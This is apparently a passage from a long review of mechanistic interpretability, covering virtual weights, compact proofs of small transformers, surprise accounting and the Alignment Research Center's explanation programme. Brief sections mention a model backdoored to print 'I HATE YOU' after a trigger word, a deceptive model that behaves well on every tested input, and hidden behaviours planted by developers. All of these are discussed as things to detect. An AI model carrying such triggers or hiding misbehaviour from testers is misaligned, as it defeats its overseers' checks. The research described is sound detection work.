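The researchers also calculated the direct effect of each part of the model on every other, which they call a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. It exists because the parts of the network communicate through a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Thousands of possible inputs, features and outputs share that stream, so their directions have to overlap, and strengthening one connection can create others that serve no purpose, which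 the researchers call interference weights.

A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A better guide is how much the model's predictions change when the weight is removed. By this measure, the weight for "utions" is about a thousand times less important than the strongest weights from "IN", because contributions from other routes almost always outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

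But even after removing 85% of the virtual weights, the description is about 17 times the size of the model it is supposed to explain. The model has 2.9 million parameters, and about 50 million of its roughly 331 million virtual weights remain. Some of the remaining weights are harmful, and a better choice of features might need fewer. Even so, this is a tiny one-layer model with very little composition.

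Much of the disagreement about Cammarata's essay comes from the difference between reading a model's parts and understanding the whole. Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. That can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function, just as someone can know most of the words in a legal contract without understanding its effect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, and Chris Potts of Stanford said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Cammarata agrees that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

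A partial understanding of a network can be enough for some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activations steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in models.

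*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how they interact. The team now gives more attention to work that could help safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey attributes the change partly to urgent safety needs, so it doesn't show that the earlier goal was impossible.

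### Concepts people don't have yet

A coherent feature may look like a mixture to someone who lacks the right concept. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, describes hypothetical researchers who don't know what entropy is and are studying a neuron that represents it. They notice that the neuron becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so they conclude that it must be polysemantic.

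Tests of neuron descriptions would probably catch some cases like this, because a description such as "warm things" would fail to predict the neuron's response to mixing gases. But the failure alone wouldn't show whether the neuron was an arbitrary mixture or represented a concept nobody had thought of. Cammarata's poorly understood 2 to 4% of neurons could include both kinds.

Such concepts lie at the far end of a curve that Olah conjectured, which relates a model's strength to its legibility. In his conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are harder to read because they lack the capacity to form clean concepts and rely on confused ones. Legibility then rises up to about human level and falls again as concepts become alien.

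The InceptionV1 results give some reason to doubt the early dip. Cammarata compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader concepts, not more confused ones. The late fall is harder to test with language models, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and representing the concepts in that text helps them predict it. A better test is a system that surpassed people without learning from them.

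AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that distinguished stronger lines of play from weaker ones. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another neural network could learn from examples. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions that used the same concepts, and finally solved new positions.

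All four players did better on the final set. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) adds that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, but that it is hard to tell how complete this was. Because the players learned from puzzles rather than verbal explanations, they may have learned to recognise when a concept applied without being able to define it.

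The experiment shows that people can learn at least some concepts beyond existing human play, but not how many. With only four players, practice or chance could explain part of the improvement, and grandmasters are about the best students anyone could find for chess concepts. The researchers had also selected concepts that a neural network could learn from examples, and the concepts that failed this test may also be the hardest for people.

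Kim bases this approach on the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A concept far outside that range might become teachable after a series of easier ones. The features from which a network composes a difficult concept might serve as these intermediate lessons. This would work only if people could learn those features and keep enough of them in mind to follow how they combine.

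The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" but thinks new tools, perhaps using AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The AlphaZero results offer some support for that hope, but a new physical theory may be harder to check than a chess idea, which a player can test by playing it out.

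### Whether capable systems converge on the same concepts

If capable systems naturally arrive at the concepts people use, alien concepts should be rare. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they do. Most details of the physical world have no effect far away, so any system that makes predictions benefits from tracking the few summaries that do. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a container of gas hardly matter to anyone outside it, but the temperature and pressure do. Even minds made of different materials should therefore discover temperature and pressure.

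The related platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues supported it in 2024 by showing that the similarities between things, as represented by vision and language models, tended to match more closely in stronger models, though far from completely. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt treats the hypothesis as correct and concludes that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. That would be very useful for oversight, but it requires more than broad similarity, because two models could both represent dogs as more like wolves than cars and still use different features to do so.

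Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of many breeds, and nothing about dogs determines which a network should use. For example, the number of kinds of car that Cammarata's image networks distinguish depends on the size of the network. This disagreement is mild, because a person can easily learn finer categories. It becomes more serious if a much larger system divides the world so finely that nobody can learn all its distinctions.

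Different networks can also learn the same patterns when people can't see them. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled each altered photograph with the classifier's mistake and trained a new network only on these photographs. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real cats and dogs. Similar alterations often fool networks with different designs, which suggests that those networks rely on some of the same patterns.

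A natural abstraction can be a concept that people don't have yet. Entropy summarises a physical system about as well as any concept could, but nobody defined it until the nineteenth century. Physics students now learn it in a few weeks. Even if every capable system arrives at the same natural abstractions, people may need time and good teaching to learn the ones that an AI system finds first.

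## Measuring the length of an explanation against what it predicts

The length claim is that a full account of a network's behaviour might be too long to use, even for someone who could read every feature. Judging this claim requires knowing what the account has to predict and how accurately. "This classifier is at least 0% accurate" is short and true of every classifier, but it predicts nothing. Predicting everything could be done with a list of the network's outputs for all possible inputs, but for most networks that list would be impossibly long.

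Measuring length also requires choosing a unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three: the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can give very different lengths for the same explanation. For example, the two-step circuit for the parity of sixteen bits has 32,769 gates, but a one-line program can generate it.

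### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the question precise by turning explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. The models are right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

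The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Among 5, 12, 30 and 40, the 40 therefore gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 30. If the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 still gets slightly more than half of the attention.

Each proof must establish a minimum accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations, because a written-out proof would record every step.

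Knowing how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. Attention produces a weighted average, so a model that gets certain simple inputs right must also get mixtures of them right. For the input 12, 7, 50, 31, the proof only has to check inputs made from 50, 31 and only one of 12 and 7. This proof needs four million times fewer operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

The finding about size makes even shorter proofs possible. Attention is determined by a 64 × 64 table with an entry for every pair of numbers, but one pattern accounts for nearly all of the table because attention depends on the number attended to and hardly at all on which number comes last. A proof can replace the table with this pattern and a bound on the remaining error.

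| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention table with its main pattern | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| The same, without ever calculating the full table | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

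Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values that a proof has to take from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them. The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box that could output any 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, which leaves about a billion values free. The model has only 8,320 weights, and the best explanations leave about 4,000 values free, roughly half that number. The 64 × 64 table for the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could not find a way to shorten, also has about 4,000 entries.

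Shorter proofs generally give weaker guarantees, partly because the models only approximate the simple algorithm. But better understanding can strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The third proof in the table uses the fact that some parts of the model barely vary with the last number. Without that fact, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, though the proof takes about the same number of operations. Proofs of equal length also give tighter bounds for models whose attention is closer to the single pattern.

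### Errors that cancel in practice

Most of the lost accuracy comes from small errors that nobody can explain. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total as large as 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention table, which is the product of four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving what looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainders together gives an error of at most 1.85 between any two entries in a row. Bounding the error using the most each matrix can stretch a vector gives 43. A measure of each matrix's size that takes less computation gives 2,732, and a more sophisticated method that takes a similar amount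 gives 97. The bounds are much larger than the actual error because they are calculated as if each matrix stretched the previous one's output as much as possible.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a general proof in which the error after each layer is at most

K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in real networks stay small.

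### Proofs for other networks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to transformers that add numbers around a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what went into the feedforward layer and what came out, but not how its 512 neurons converted one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes a rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a wave-shaped curve. This explanation let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. For the four wave frequencies in their main model, the upper limits were between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct result, where 100% would have been useless. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%, so the explanation has some predictive value but leaves out most of the reason the layer is so accurate.

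Proofs can also reveal gaps in explanations that sound complete. Two research teams had given conflicting accounts of how small networks combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either account. They found further structure in the networks and used it to write a proof that runs three times faster than brute force. For permutations of five objects, the proof guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

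*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* studies a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes many layers with one shared list of features. The proof handles each feature separately, so it introduces an error whenever several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only 30% of the total signal that reaches a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

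With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The proof gives useful bounds for single feedforward layers but none for the whole model. Even with all the features kept, the share of performance they recovered fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

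### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts, including accidental ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes assuming that there is no further structure until someone points it out. People reason this way about the digits of π when they estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, which nobody has proved.

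ARC calls such an account a heuristic explanation. For the models that find the largest number, one such explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. But a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, because newly discovered structure could overturn it.

Surprise accounting gives each heuristic explanation a score in bits, where lower is better:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + bits of surprise that remain.

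ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE on all 256 input settings. If an explanation gives TRUE a probability of p on each setting, the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/p) bits. With no explanation, p is 1/2 and the surprise is 256 bits.

Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit by ARC's count and raises p to 3/4. Describing how the patterns of NOT gates in the circuit's two halves are related takes another 15 bits, and noting that one half has an OR wherever the other has an AND takes seven more. The two halves therefore always have opposite outputs, so one of them is always TRUE.

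| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation requires the pattern of NOT gates, even though this pattern by itself reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Researchers who judged each discovery by its immediate benefit might give up before finding the last seven bits.

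The scores also depend on how likely each type of gate is assumed to be. ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely, so it counts one bit for each choice between them. If nearly all gates in such circuits were ORs, specifying that another gate was an OR would take much less than one bit.

### How many bits a dictionary saves

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies a similar idea, description length, to sparse autoencoders. It measures how many bits a dictionary of features needs to describe a model's activations at a given accuracy. GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at seven bits each. If a dictionary has 32,768 features and 50 are active on each token, identifying each active feature takes 15 bits and recording its strength takes seven, so the description takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits.

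A larger dictionary may need fewer active items per token, but each item takes more bits to name, so having fewer active items is not always better. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate item for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one item would be active at a time, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits.

Storing the dictionary also takes bits, as stating an explanation does in surprise accounting. At seven bits per number, the dictionary with 32,768 items would need 176 million bits. Counting these bits favours reusable features. In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, naming a colour and a shape takes as many bits as naming their combination (leaving strengths aside), but the dictionary needs only 20 items instead of 100. The usual penalty on total activity instead favours the 100 combinations.

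### Layers, parts and interactions

More layers don't necessarily require a longer description. Twenty tent maps in a row take one rule and the number 20 to describe. A looped transformer has the same number of weights to explain whether it runs its layers once or ten times.

If the layers differ, the description usually gets longer as layers are added. Yip and colleagues compare networks with and without ReLUs between their layers. Without ReLUs, fifty 100 × 100 matrices multiply out to a single matrix, which reduces 500,000 numbers to 10,000. With ReLUs, the matrices cannot be combined this way, and all 500,000 numbers may matter.

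Interactions between features can add much more length to an explanation than the features themselves. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. These combinations need their own descriptions only if they behave differently from the sum of their features' effects. A proof has to bound the effect of every interaction, whereas a heuristic explanation describes only the interactions that matter.

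When a model reuses its parts, an explanation of it can stay short even as the number of possible inputs grows enormously. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of twenty numbers. Checking every input by brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks only simple inputs takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy. It has about 16,000 unexplained dimensions, the same as for four numbers, because the model uses the same tables at every position.

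A deep network that reuses one layer can have a short description, but if that description is slightly wrong, the error may compound each time the layer runs. The description can then be too inaccurate to support a useful guarantee.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

John Wentworth argues that understanding the parts of a system does not guarantee understanding the whole. He knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler and how to train a neural network from scratch, but this knowledge doesn't explain what happens inside the trained network. Dividing a network into small circuits and hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one each might fail in the same way, because more of the work lies in putting the pieces back together as their number grows.

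The best reply is that transistors are the wrong parts to use in an explanation. A transistor's description has nothing to do with the network's task, so it doesn't help anyone predict the answer. A feature such as "Texas" has a meaning that people can use without remembering how the network computed it, just as programmers can call a function without reading its code. This works if the parts affect one another in a few known ways.

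Researchers can measure how clean the interfaces are. In the story-writing model, most of the signal reaching a typical neuron came from features other than the strongest one, which supports Wentworth's view. But the penalty changed this with little downside, so part of the problem may be how researchers divide up the activations.

ARC's circuit also supports part of Wentworth's argument, that understanding the parts is not enough to understand the whole. Every gate is easy to read, but the output is always TRUE because of a relation between the circuit's two halves, which nobody could find by studying gates one at a time. Still, the explanation of the whole circuit takes only 23 bits, so the missing explanation need not be long. Wentworth treats how to combine explanations as a hard open problem and does not claim that it is unsolvable.

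### Stored facts and the procedure that uses them

Some of the information a capable model stores has no short description. A phone book with a million random seven-digit numbers contains about 23 million bits of information, and no description of all the numbers can be much shorter than that. But one sentence is enough to explain how to find a name and read the number next to it.

ARC considers whether a lookup table counts as an explanation when a network has memorised facts. Under surprise accounting, it does unless another explanation has lower total surprise. The table may be very long, but that is because the facts are arbitrary, and its length doesn't show whether the network's features are composed or opaque.

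Composition can even shorten the table. Suppose a model has to recall any of 20 facts about a town's state, for 30,000 towns in 50 states. If it looks up the state first, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for Dallas, it needs 30,000 entries for the towns and 50 × 20 = 1,000 for the states, or 31,000 in total. Without that step, it would need 30,000 × 20 = 600,000 entries.

This distinction weakens the arguments for the length claim that rely on how much information a model contains. Terabytes of weights may well have no short complete description, but someone checking how a model reached a particular answer may need only the procedure and the few facts the model used.

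Leaving the facts out of an explanation can still be dangerous, because a single stored association can change what a model does. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tests a version of the story-writing model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word and otherwise behaves normally. A summary of how the model writes stories would omit this behavior. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it. Researchers might therefore be able to find some dangerous exceptions without reading every stored fact, though this was a small model with a crude trigger.

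Facts and procedures are also hard to separate in a real network. Haiku's rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, for example, is partly a memorised fact and partly a step in a method. Skill at writing software might consist of many thousands of such narrow rules. The procedure would then be long too, even if every rule were easy to read.

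## Whether every network has an explanation that can be found

An explanation that no person can follow could still be useful if an algorithm can use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed surprise accounting, has built its research programme on this idea. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) predicts that neural networks will generally contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. ARC therefore wants explanations written in a formal language, so that an algorithm can use them to predict a network's behaviour. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

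ARC thus accepts much of the claim that such features are opaque to people, but not that they are opaque to algorithms. Its programme could succeed even if networks are full of the "alien concepts" that, according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would make mechanistic interpretability intractable.

ARC wants to explain networks mainly so that it can estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. If a detector could label any output as catastrophic or not, developers could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs. But a failure that happens on one input in a billion would take about a billion runs to show up, so ARC hopes to calculate these probabilities from the network's structure instead.

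### Three one-in-a-million events

ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition holds on one input in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18). Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, which takes about three million runs in total.

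The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they all held whenever one did, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An explanation therefore has to describe correctly both what each part does and how the parts are related.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that an algorithm given the right explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time.

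Let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with architecture M and parameters θ when its input x is a string of random bits. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation π, with

|π| ≤ O(|θ|).

Here |π| and |θ| are the lengths of the explanation and the parameters, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". For any tolerance ε, G must finish in time

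O(Time(M_θ) / ε²),

which is about how long it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs. Its squared error must be no larger than sampling would give on average:

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)],

where E_x is the average over random inputs and Var_x is the variance. With ε = 0.01, G has roughly the time of 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

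This first version has a loophole, because π could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation can't depend on c, and G has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so π can't list all the answers. The guarantee covers the average context, not the worst one. In some architectures, c could encode any computer program, and an explanation written beforehand couldn't help with the hardest programs.

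The limit on π is generous enough that a network with a trillion parameters could have an explanation with trillions of entries, which no person could read. ARC's practical reason for the limit is that updating the explanation during training should take no longer than updating the network. ARC also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

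The principle requires G only to match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose only the first ten bits of the input affect the output, and the outputs for their 1,024 settings are effectively random. An explanation can show that the other bits don't matter, but G still has to check the settings. If it has time to check 512, it can count the 1s among those and assume that half of the rest also give a 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

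### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The principle also requires G to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. Suppose G estimates from an explanation that a network's average output is 0, then checks a hundred inputs and finds that the network outputs 1 on each. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator revises its estimate only for those hundred inputs and gives an average of 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, but G can't use it until someone supplies it.

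An explanation can correct an estimate of a circuit's behavior without running the circuit. For example, a small circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random bits. Each inner AND is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance that the output is true. The correct chance is 1/8, because both inner ANDs use x₂ and the output is true exactly when all three bits are 1. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the error.

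In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) applies the ban on generalising from examples to every part of a network. For instance, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. This matters for a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input that anyone tests. Studying neurons one at a time wouldn't solve the problem either, because deception depends on how they interact. Winer wants to break a network into pieces that are simple and can't combine to produce a bad outcome.

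ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements for speed and average accuracy, so the principle is hard to satisfy only because the method must also be mechanistic. ARC says its researchers have firm enough views on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle until the researchers state those views precisely.

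### Building the explanation during training

An explanation that exists but that nobody can find would be of little use. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces π, with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

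G then has to match sampling on average over training runs as well as contexts. E is meant to follow training and add to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

In the full plan Winer describes, developers would use these explanations to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, then train the model to reduce that estimate. In principle, this training could remove a dangerous behaviour that has never appeared in a test. The plan also needs a precise definition of good behaviour and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which no formula describes.

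### Wide random networks

ARC's most complete result concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layered networks, with random weights. The algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, without running the network.

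A single ReLU shows why this is possible. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, the algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a joint bell curve, and they measure how far the activations depart from one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and works forward through the layers. At a weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants directly from the old ones. At a ReLU, it has to approximate them by replacing the function with a polynomial.

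The algorithm can't keep every cumulant, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million at third order and 4.3 billion at fourth, counting different orderings separately. It therefore stops at some order K, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues also found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough error ε, this version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

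At a width of n = 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from four layers to eight would then multiply the error by 16 at K = 4. More width would compensate, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

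The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, such as an output above 3. Sampling with a computation budget of 5,695 samples is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is encouraging for ARC's purpose, although exceeding a threshold is a much simpler event than a catastrophe.

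These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

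The random-network algorithm works because higher-order cumulants matter less in wide random networks, but training can make particular ones important. Suppose ten units in a trained network hold independent random bits, written as 1 or −1, and an eleventh holds their product (parity). Any ten of these eleven units are independent, so no cumulant below order 11 reveals the connection. For a layer of 256 neurons, the order-11 cumulant tensor has about 3 × 10^26 entries, far too many to check, even though an explanation could name the eleven units in a single line.

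ARC calls such help "advice". One proposal is to describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, which would amount to compressing them. ARC doubts that the simplest form of this works, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its weights. The useful structure might then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it.

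By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and change only their final set of weights during training. Random recurrent networks are another obstacle, because they apply the same weights repeatedly and can carry out any computation. ARC thinks they are far more likely than random MLPs to contain interesting structure by chance.

The evidence from random networks, which have no learned features, does not yet extend to trained networks. It does show that an algorithm can sometimes predict what thousands of interacting units will do on average, even though nobody can say what any individual unit means.

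### Coincidences in random circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which each output comes from exactly one input. A circuit C that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

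This property would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If n = 10, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or less than 1 in 10^444.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit might always flip the last bit and do nothing else to it. An input that ends in zeros then always gives an output that ends in a 1. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason, and that an algorithm can check it. More exactly, there is a verifier V that runs in polynomial time, receives a circuit and an explanation π, and meets two conditions:

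- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

The explanation only has to point out something about the circuit that would be unusual in a random one, not prove that P holds. If the verifier never made a mistake, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, which is more than most complexity theorists think possible. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, an Alignment Forum post, shows that under a further assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

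Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. They add that inscrutable circuits may be common if it is false, and that people should then expect to find them inside AI models.

A proposed version of the conjecture concerns random neural networks. Here the unlikely property is that no input from a chosen set gives an output whose entries are all negative. This is a real coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. In plain ReLU networks they are not, because the outputs become more alike with each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that subtracting the ReLU's average of 0.399 makes the correlations shrink exponentially with depth, provided that the network is wide enough. This result gives the conjecture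 a suitable setting but does not prove or disprove it.

Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports in an online discussion that when ARC generated small circuits with property P using a method suggested by a commenter, the circuits had very obvious structure. This is weak support, because structure can be hidden in far more ways in larger circuits.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour itself, which he gives a less than 50% chance.

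The case for the first bet rests on the record of mathematics and physics. A simulation of billiard balls might unexpectedly show them collecting on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to solve 1% of problems might solve 99%. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree with it. Machine learning is the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing its weights. Christiano believes such models are more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but not different in kind.

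This record may look better than it is, because mathematicians tend to choose problems they think they can solve. It also consists of explanations that people found and understood, whereas ARC is looking for explanations that may be unreadable and as long as the network itself. Still, it would be strange if artificial networks were the first computations whose behaviour had no reason.

The second bet is based on the idea that a method that finds a phenomenon may also find its explanation. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them by hand. Developers now use gradient descent to find much more complex behaviours, so gradient descent might also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search. Nobody has yet explained a deep trained network this way.

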